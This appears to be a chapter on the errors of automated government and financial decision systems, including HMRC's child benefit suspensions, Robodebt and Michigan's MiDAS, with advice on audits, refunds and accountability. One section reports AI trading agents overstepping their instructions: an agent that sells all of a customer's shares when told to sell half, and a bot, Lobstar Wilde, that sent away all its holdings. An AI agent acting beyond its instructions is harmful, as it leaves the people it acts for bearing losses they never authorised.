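In the British case, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended payments of child benefit, which it pays to about 6.9 million families. HMRC told the country's public spending auditor that staff, not software, suspended each payment, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), so these were not strictly notify-only decisions. But the staff acted on a list from a data match and suspended each payment before hearing from the parent, so the result for the parent was much the same.

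Parents can lose child benefit if they move abroad. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, matched claimants against airlines' passenger records and picked out those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The records showed who planned to travel, not who did, so a family that cancelled a flight could appear to have left. A family could also appear never to have returned if it flew out and came home by ferry, or flew back to Dublin and drove across the border to Northern Ireland.

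HMRC knew in 2024 that travel records alone were not enough to show that a claimant had moved abroad. In a pilot that year, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed about an eighth of the matches they investigated. HMRC then suspended payments to 3,656 claimants, 61% of whom turned out to be ineligible.

For the wider rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too hard for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of one, which nobody at HMRC had planned or noticed. Many parents received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments in 23,794 cases.

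Each family saw only a puzzling mistake about its own holiday. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry* reports that Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in 2023 and cancelled it because of illness, and that she received a letter about it two years later. In The Detail's *HMRC 'urgently reviewing' flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, Simon Pilbrow describes a five-day holiday in Vienna from which HMRC said he had not returned. Journalists at The Detail and the Guardian connected such cases.

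By 27 July 2026, HMRC had classed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with 100 cases still open, according to its chief executive's letter to parliament (Marks, 2026). Roughly 60% of the suspensions therefore affected families who were entitled to the money. Some of the 9,300 may also be eligible, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied. That number has fallen by 300 since March as people had decisions overturned.

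Early counts were misleading. In January, HMRC reported that 17,048 people had their payments back, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC later corrected this count, which had wrongly included cases it had never opened (Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026)). Even in the corrected figures, only 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, compared with 41% two months later, because eligible parents answered quickly and HMRC closed most of the other cases after getting no answer. An operator in the middle of a mass correction should expect this pattern and not estimate its error rate from the first cases to close.

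When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it gave parents a month to answer before it suspended payments, and another month afterwards. It brought back the payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and excluded people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. At first, staff opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked every one. Marks reports that the parents in almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible. More than half therefore received the new letter with nothing to correct, but most of them probably kept their money while they replied.

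### Auditing a random sample

All three authorities could have found their error by checking a small number of cases against evidence that the software had not used. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance of meeting at least one wrong decision among n randomly chosen cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, each case has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that 299 cases in a row are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times, or just under 5%. So 299 cases give a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, and 298 fall just short. The number needed depends heavily on the error rate:

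| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases for a 95% chance of meeting an error |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of decisions hardly affects the sample size auditors need. An agency with five million cases needs a random sample of 299, the same number as an agency with fifty thousand. If its auditors find no errors in the sample, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, though it may not be zero.

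Auditors also have to recognise the error when they see it. If they notice only 40% of wrong decisions, as reviewers in some experiments did, they need to check 748 cases instead of 299. An auditor who reran Robodebt's averaging would have confirmed every debt, however large the sample. To find the error, she would have had to get payslips for the fortnights in question and check whether the law allowed averaging.

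The operator needs separate samples of the people its system flagged and the people it did not flag. In the UK, the 23,794 suspended families were among 6.9 million, so a sample of 299 from the whole population would contain about one of them. Because 60% of the suspended families were eligible, thorough checks of only five of them would have given a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong suspension.

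HMRC expected some wrong suspensions, however, since 39% of its enquiries in the pilot had concerned eligible families. Its auditors would therefore have needed to check whether the rate had risen. A sample of 100 would have included about 60 eligible families, give or take ten, which is too many to explain by chance if the true share were still 39%. HMRC partly attributes the higher share to letting parents confirm their eligibility by phone, which may have let some ineligible parents through. Checking documents would also have shown whether that had happened.

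Checking a sample of the people the system did not flag can reveal missed fraud and underpayments, and may show that the same fault affects people who never received a letter.

Even a good random sample can contain too few people from a small group. Northern Ireland accounted for 826 of the UK suspensions, and 744 of those families (90%) were eligible. A sample of 299 suspensions would have included about ten from Northern Ireland. That might have been enough to spot a 90% error rate, but not one only moderately higher than elsewhere. Operators should therefore sample more heavily from groups whose data are likely to be incomplete, such as people who live near a land border or have several employers.

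### Watching for clusters of reversals

An audit might take place every month or quarter. Between audits, objections and phone calls can reveal a shared error, but only if someone counts them together. Staff should record the precise cause of each reversal, including the rule, the source of the data and the version of the software. An entry such as "new evidence received" is too vague to help because it describes almost every successful objection. In Michigan, several thousand entries reading "wages averaged over a quarter" would have led managers to the faulty rule.

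A simple threshold can help identify a cluster of reversals that is unlikely to be chance. If a rule normally leads to three reversals a week, nine or more would occur by chance about once in five years, so nine in one week is a good reason to pull the files and compare them.

Phone calls come earlier than reversals. The National Audit Office published weekly figures for the child benefit suspensions:

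| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 September 2025 | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |

HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, so the number of calls alone did not look alarming. The share in the last column is more informative because it accounts for the growth in cases. It had roughly tripled within two weeks, though it had reached similar levels, 9 or 10%, in August, when there were few cases. A manager who saw it reach 13% could have had staff ring back 50 callers and check their payroll records the same day. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October. It opened more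 than 14,000 of the suspended cases after the week of 29 September. If 60% of those families were eligible too, stopping earlier would have prevented about 8,500 of them from losing payments.

HMRC most closely watched the number of ineligible claims and the money saved. Neither figure would have revealed the error, since every eligible parent who gave up and did not reply counted as a saving. In Michigan, too, lawyers noticed a jump in appeals against fraud findings while the agency was describing the system as a success.

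A single tribunal ruling can reveal an error repeated across many cases. If a tribunal finds that averaging income to calculate a debt is unlawful, the same reasoning applies to every debt calculated that way, whereas a finding that an official misread a payslip requires the agency to correct only one case. Whoever receives a ruling should therefore have to record whether it would change other decisions, and send it to someone with the power to stop them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* recommends that all agencies subject to tribunal review take a strategic approach to learning from the tribunal's decisions.

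### Stopping decisions and collection

As with a trading system, an operator with good reason to suspect a shared error should stop the faulty rule before working out how many people it affects. HMRC could not have known in mid-October that 60% of the families were eligible, but it didn't need that figure to decide on a two-week pause, which would only have delayed the recovery of some money.

The stop must also cover collection, even if separate software or outside debt collectors handle it. barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, quotes evidence to an Australian Senate inquiry about a woman with a brain injury whose debt was under review. Her file recorded that recovery should pause, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Staff eventually told her adviser that a computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it. An agency can find such gaps beforehand by marking a test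 debt as disputed and checking whether any system still tries to collect it.

### Finding people who never objected

Michigan's review of fraud findings from the MiDAS period shows how few people an agency would reach if it corrected only disputed cases. Appeals had settled 4,955 of the cases, or about 7%. The state then reviewed the 62,784 in which the person had not appealed, and most of the wrong findings were among them.

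To find everyone affected, the operator has to search its decisions for the conditions that triggered the fault. This is easy if the operator stored the inputs and the rule version with each decision. In Australia, staff would look for every debt calculated partly or wholly from averaged income, including those that people had already paid or that an official later recalculated. The search must also cover people who have left the country or changed their names, and people who have died, since their estates may have a claim.

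The list will include some people who owe money, so the operator has to decide whether to re-examine each case before cancelling any debts. Suppose an agency's list has 10,000 debts of $2,000, of which 85% are wrong. At an hour per case, ten officials would need more than six months to check them all. Meanwhile the agency would be holding or demanding $17 million that people don't owe. If it cancelled every debt at once, it would give up $3 million that people do owe.

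The agency can avoid most of both losses by cancelling all the debts and returning all the money now, then sending a new bill where it later finds proper evidence. Some of the $3 million will be hard to recover, but the agency, which made the error, bears that cost. If only 5% of the debts were wrong, it might be enough to pause collection while officials checked each case.

Michigan adopted a similar presumption for averaged wages, reversing fraud findings based on them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. An agency can also handle an accusation of fraud separately from a debt. Where software had inferred fraud from silence alone, Michigan could have withdrawn every such finding and penalty immediately and recalculated any overpayment later.

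Speed matters because the harm continues until the error is undone. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but did not finish reviewing them until August 2017. In the UK, HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and had restored payments to 5,327 parents by mid-November 2025, within about a month of recognising the problem. Those parents did not have to prove anything, because the check used records that HMRC had held all along.

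### Repaying without an application

If an operator knows whom it has overcharged and by how much, asking those people to apply for a refund repeats the mistake of relying on objections, because those who didn't answer the first letter are unlikely to answer a second.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would have no right to claim compensation under the latest settlement unless they registered. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, fewer than three in ten of the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. The others probably stayed silent for much the same reasons that people don't object to individual decisions.

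The government already held most of the information it needed for the fixed payments, since its own records show whose money it had recovered. But the total available was fixed at $475 million, and paying $1,750 to all 381,000 people who had repaid something would have cost about $667 million. Some of them qualify only for the smaller payment, but paying everyone would probably still have meant less for each person. However, any money left over goes back to the government, not to the people who failed to register.

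Requiring people to apply makes sense for losses that the operator can't see. An agency knows that it took $2,000 from a woman's tax refund, but not that she then missed her rent and lost her flat. It can repay the $2,000 with interest automatically and invite her to claim for the rest. HMRC restored and backdated child benefit for the families it found to be eligible, but paid compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 of the more than 14,000 people whose benefit it had wrongly suspended. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had fared, but it may reflect how few people ask for compensation more than how few were harmed.

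The refund should cover everything that followed from the error, including penalties, interest, collection fees and any amount the agency took from later benefits to recover the false debt. A large refund can also reduce a means-tested benefit by raising the recipient's savings. Services Australia doesn't treat the settlement payments as income but still asks recipients to report changes in their bank balances. Before repaying thousands of people on low incomes, an operator should check whether its own software will cut their benefits because of the refunds.

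### Telling people what happened

An operator should send the money, or at least cancel the debt, before it writes to people. A message that promises an unexpected refund and asks for bank details looks like fraud. When the adviser in the Senate evidence first asked about the automated calls, the agency's own staff told her the calls were probably a scam. If the agency has already returned the money to the account it came from, it only has to explain the payment in its letter.

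Besides what any usable notice contains, the agency should state plainly in the letter that the decision was wrong and that the person did nothing to cause it, and explain how she can claim for further losses. People whose refund failed, for example because they had closed the account, need a separate letter with a phone number they can check on the agency's website.

Other organisations may have acted on the error. An employer that deducted money from wages for an alleged fraud may still believe the accusation, and a debt collector may still have the person on its list. The operator should ask each of them in writing to correct their records, because the affected person often doesn't know who received the false information.

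People who objected earlier and lost need particular attention. They pointed out the mistake, perhaps years before the agency admitted it, and an official upheld the decision anyway. A standard letter about "an error in our system" would leave them wondering whether the rejection of their objection still counts, so the agency should tell them explicitly that it has withdrawn that rejection.

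## Who answers for a decision no person made

Suppose the employer of the nurse in Stuttgart reports €2,000 too much, the software accepts the figure, and she pays too much tax. No official handled her return, but the mistake still gives rise to four separate duties:

- Someone has to explain the decision. The tax office can tell her which figure it used, though only her employer may know why it was wrong.
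- Someone has to put it right. The office must amend the assessment, even after the deadline for objecting.
- Someone has to pay. The office refunds the tax, while she bears the cost of her own time and of anything she borrowed in the meantime.
- Someone may face discipline. In this case probably nobody does, because a payroll clerk's typing error rarely calls for more than a correction.

An operator can perform one of these duties and neglect the others. For example, it may refund every wrong bill without finding out who approved the faulty rule.

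### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People normally hold someone responsible only for what that person could control and foresee. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every month, and the model starts to freeze the accounts of students who collect rent from their flatmates. No programmer wrote that rule, and the bank's staff could not have predicted that the model would learn it. On Matthias's view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the staff. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

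Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when no person made a decision, people will blame the wrong one for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator with little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

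Others reply that people create such gaps by the way they organise their work. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether anyone answers for a machine depends on the practices people agree on, not on the technology alone. At the bank, people approved the model, set the threshold for freezing an account, and decided how many staff would answer calls from customers whose accounts were frozen. They could all expect that some honest customers would lose access to their money, even though they could not know that a particular student would be one of them.

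That is enough to make the bank correct the mistake and pay for it. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees cause at work even if the managers did nothing wrong, and the same principle could apply to software. Any gap in responsibility mainly concerns blame, because disciplining a manager is harder to justify unless she knew of the problem or was careless about finding out.

Matthias's argument also applies only to machines that learn, whereas the systems at Knight, Citigroup, Michigan's unemployment agency and Robodebt followed written rules. Anyone could have worked out by hand that averaging income would credit a jobless person with earnings she never had. If nobody answered for that error, unpredictable software can't be the reason.

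### Fines for trading firms

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for its 2012 malfunction, in the first case the SEC brought under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million Knight had already lost. By then, Knight had become part of KCG Holdings through a merger, so some of the shareholders who bore the penalty may not have owned Knight at the time of the malfunction.

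The Market Access Rule requires a firm's chief executive to certify every year that its controls comply, so that one person is answerable. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, a weaker claim. The SEC found that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error.

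Better wording would not have improved the controls. Everyone who signed believed that Knight complied, but the firm's written description of its controls was incomplete, and the chief executive knew that staff were still revising it. Until July 2012, the description left out a desk that had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers had to spend considerable time finding what was missing before they could judge whether the controls worked.

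British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million over the failures behind its trader's mistaken order in 2022. The FCA imposed £27,766,200, reduced from £39,666,000 by a 30% discount for settling, and the PRA imposed £33,880,000. At the May 2024 exchange rate, the fines came to about $78 million, well above the bank's $48 million trading loss.

Citigroup's case is a good test of Elish's concern, because a trader had typed a number into the wrong field and clicked past the warnings. The FCA still focused on the firm, criticising it for lacking a hard block and for the design of its warnings. The SEC likewise brought its case against Knight, not against the technician who had missed a server.

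In both cases the firm paid the fine, but such fines normally go to the public treasury, not to investors who traded at distorted prices. Since 2016, Britain has also required banks to assign their main areas of business to named senior managers. If a breach occurs in a manager's area, regulators can sanction her for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder for a bank to claim that nobody was responsible for the system.

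### The tax letter in Pintarich

An authority can avoid answering for a decision if a court finds that it never made one. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including some $335,000 in late-payment interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The software produced a letter, which he did not read before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, an amount it described as including interest.

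That was only about $18,000 more than the tax. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him the letter had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already decided to cancel most of the interest and had no power to decide again.

Two of the three appeal judges ruled against him in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). They agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one. But in their view a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of it, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. The officer had never considered cancelling the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority, and he could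 not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The majority held that there was no decision because nobody had reached a conclusion. They accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would probably be rare.

Justice Kerr dissented. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. If an authority could renounce such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking, nobody could rely on its correspondence. Kerr also noted that software increasingly makes decisions without any human mental process, and said the legal concept of a decision therefore has to change. He doubted that such cases would be rare and pointed out that the bank might not have lent the money without the letter.

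The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty*). Pintarich might have done better to argue that the letter was a contract, or a promise he had relied on. The appeal judges had declined to consider those arguments because he did not raise them at the trial, where the tax office could have answered them with evidence.

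If courts applied the majority's test literally, notify-only decisions would not count as decisions, since nobody reaches a conclusion about the individual case. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every legal issue. A statute can also settle the matter, as the German Fiscal Code does for tax assessments and an Australian law does for the registration of business names. Without such a statute, an authority could try to disown an automated letter that favours the recipient, and someone who receives an automated demand could argue that the demand has no legal force. Kerr's approach suits automated systems better because people can act only on what an authority sends them, not on what its staff were thinking.

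### The lawsuits over MiDAS

People whom MiDAS had falsely accused of fraud sued the state agency in 2015 for seizing their pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement funded with money the state legislature had set aside (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024), so Michigan's taxpayers paid for the agency's mistake.

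About 3,000 people share the settlement and get back more than the agency took from them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. One reason for the difference is that anyone who sues the state over such a loss must generally give notice within six months, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this period began when the agency took the money. The judge who approved the settlement praised it as a full recovery or better, but only for the people the lawyers could represent within the court's limits. Even people who qualified had to send in a claim form by 14 April 2023 (State of Michigan, 2023, *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April*).

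A separate settlement concerned the false findings themselves. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that one of the lawyers expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to have their findings reversed, and many to get refunds as well. On these figures, more than ten people could have their records corrected for each one who shared in the $20 million.

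In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, claimants sued agency officials and companies that had worked on the software. An appeals court ruled in 2019 that the officials were not immune, at that stage of the case, from the claim that they had denied people due process. A private company generally has to respect constitutional rights such as due process only when its work counts as an act of the state. A claimant who sues a supplier also has to connect the false accusation against her to the part of the system the company supplied, which she can hardly do without seeing the software and its logs.

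### What happened to the people behind Robodebt

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended several investigations of individuals, in a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One was Scott Morrison, later prime minister, who was minister for social services when the cabinet approved the scheme. The Royal Commission accused him of knowingly allowing the cabinet to be misled. The others were senior public servants, including Kathryn Campbell, who led the department that ran the scheme.

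A separate inquiry examined whether officials had followed the public service's code of conduct, which requires honesty, care and diligence. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had breached the code 97 times. It named only two, both former department heads. Campbell had committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that the department sought legal advice in 2017. Her successor, Renée Leon, had committed 13, including telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain".

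The law did not allow sanctions against former department heads, so neither faced a penalty. If they apply to work for the public service within five years, they must disclose the finding when asked. Only four of the 12 were still public servants. The inquiry recommended sanctions for them, such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but one retired before the sanction could take effect.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined a narrower question, and in March 2026 it found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department in 2015 by telling them that the proposal would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors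 because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. Key admissions from the investigation could not be used at a trial (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

Campbell and Morrison were among the four people the investigators cleared. This is compatible with the earlier findings about Campbell, since an official can be careless without being corrupt. Justice Murphy drew a similar distinction in his 2021 judgment on the first settlement. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

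Morrison's case depended on how far a minister may rely on officials' sign-off. The proposal was one of 51 in his department's budget submission, and ministers worked mainly from summaries, in meetings that lasted four to six hours. The department heads had signed off on the proposal as needing no new law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) concluded that he was entitled to rely on this, and that a minister may be "ultimately responsible" for a faulty proposal without any personal failing. Morrison (2026) welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*.

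The reasoning is fair to Morrison, but it also shows that a series of approvals can guarantee little. The investigators thought that if he had asked the head of his department why the scheme needed no new law, the question would have passed down through Wilson to her staff, who had changed their minds after talking to the department that wanted the scheme. Several people could therefore approve the proposal in good faith even though nobody had obtained independent legal advice. The investigators thought such advice would very likely have stopped the proposal from being approved unless the law was changed.

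After these inquiries, the government declared all the investigations complete in Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. By then the state had corrected the debts and agreed to pay compensation, but few individuals faced any formal consequence. The benefits agency had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She told the news agency AAP that the outcome was "grossly disappointing but not surprising", in a report carried by Canberra Daily.

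The inquiries mostly criticized senior people, and the Australian Public Service Commission acknowledged that junior staff had raised concerns and been ignored, so Elish's warning doesn't describe this outcome well. Matthias's gap doesn't describe it either, because people designed, approved and defended the scheme. They largely escaped punishment because they had left their jobs or because investigators could not prove what they knew.

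### When a customer's own agent trades

Contracts largely determine who pays when a private investor's AI agent makes a bad trade. The comparison site Finder read the disclosures of five US platforms and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer, according to K99.1FM's *What happens to your money* (2026). Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, and customers accept all the risk of their trades. Public makes customers responsible for checking an agent's instructions before they activate it.

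Suppose a customer tells her agent to sell half of her 100 shares if the price falls below $50, and it sells all of them. If she sold at $50 and the price has risen to $53 by the time she notices, buying back the 50 shares she meant to keep costs her $150 more than she received for them. Robinhood sends customers a message about each trade, and its support staff can compare the instruction with what the agent did. She may therefore get a clear explanation but no money back.

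Investor insurance doesn't help her either. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets are missing, but not losses from a trade the customer didn't intend. A mistake outside a brokerage account can be even harder to recover from. In February 2026, a bot called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency but instead sent all its holdings, worth about $250,000 according to the bot.

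A broker can't use a contract to escape every duty. US securities law voids any clause that waives compliance with it, so the broker must still run its market access checks. Regulation Best Interest also requires brokers to act in a private customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. If the customer brings her own agent, the broker has probably recommended nothing, but if the platform's own AI suggested the strategy, she has a stronger argument that the duty applies. Regulators and Congress have been asking about these agents since the platforms introduced them, but for now a customer should assume that she bears the loss.

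### What an operator should have on file

Investigators took more than a decade to establish who had misled whom about Robodebt. An operator can save most of that work by recording five things while its system runs. The entries below are invented, for a bank that declines card payments:

| Record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A named owner for each type of decision | The head of card fraud owns declines; a different manager owns account freezes; each has a named deputy |
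| The version and data behind each decision | Model 14.2; €900; first purchase from this shop; score 0.98 |
| Who approved each threshold | The head of card fraud approved 0.97 on 3 March after a test on past payments; it expires on 3 September |
| Who received each alert | Refusals reached 3% at 14:02; the analyst on duty answered at 14:03 and switched to identity checks at 14:06 |
| The right to inspect a vendor's system | The bank may run test payments, examine the scoring method and obtain logs within five working days |

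The owner should be able to change the rule or stop the system, and a successor's name should replace hers in the file on the day she leaves the job. In January 2017, the acting head of the Australian department that ran Robodebt asked for advice on the scheme's legal basis. Lawyers drafted several versions of the advice over the following week. One recommended getting outside advice, but a later version left this out. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the lawyers thought they needed instructions from the part of the department that ran the scheme, and one believed that his branch was still waiting for its answer. The witnesses denied that anyone had told them to stop. If the question had had a named owner and a deadline, the department would at least have known that nobody had answered it.

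An operator can borrow from the EU's rules on algorithmic trading when it records changes to its thresholds. RTS 6 requires firms to record when they made each material change to their software, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A tax office or bank should also record the reason and the evidence, so that a later reviewer can tell whether the reason still holds. It should keep any legal opinion on the decision rule in the same place.

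Under Robodebt, the Australian government asked people to account for income from at least five years earlier. An authority that can reopen old cases should keep its own records for at least as long as it can do so, and until any dispute over a decision has ended. It can restrict access to the personal data in the meantime.

Buying the software doesn't transfer these duties to the vendor. Under RTS 6, a trading firm remains fully responsible for systems it buys or outsources. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A benefits agency outside such rules has to negotiate these rights before it signs, because a vendor has little reason to grant them once a dispute has begun. The contract should also cover the vendor's own suppliers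 and let the agency keep its decision records if it changes vendor.

The alert record needs the most care, because a log of messages can easily give a false impression of control. Knight's 97 emails reached its staff, but a delivery record shows only that a message arrived. To hold a person responsible for what followed, an operator would also need to show that that person had a duty to act on the message, enough time and information to understand it, and the authority to stop the system.

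Without those details, an operator can misuse the log to shift blame. A record that Citigroup's trader received 711 warnings would sound damning if it left out how few of them were visible. Similarly, if a customer's agent has already sold her shares, a notification on her phone proves that the broker told her about the sale, but not that she agreed to it or could have prevented it. The log should therefore record when the recipient received the message and what she could still do at that point.
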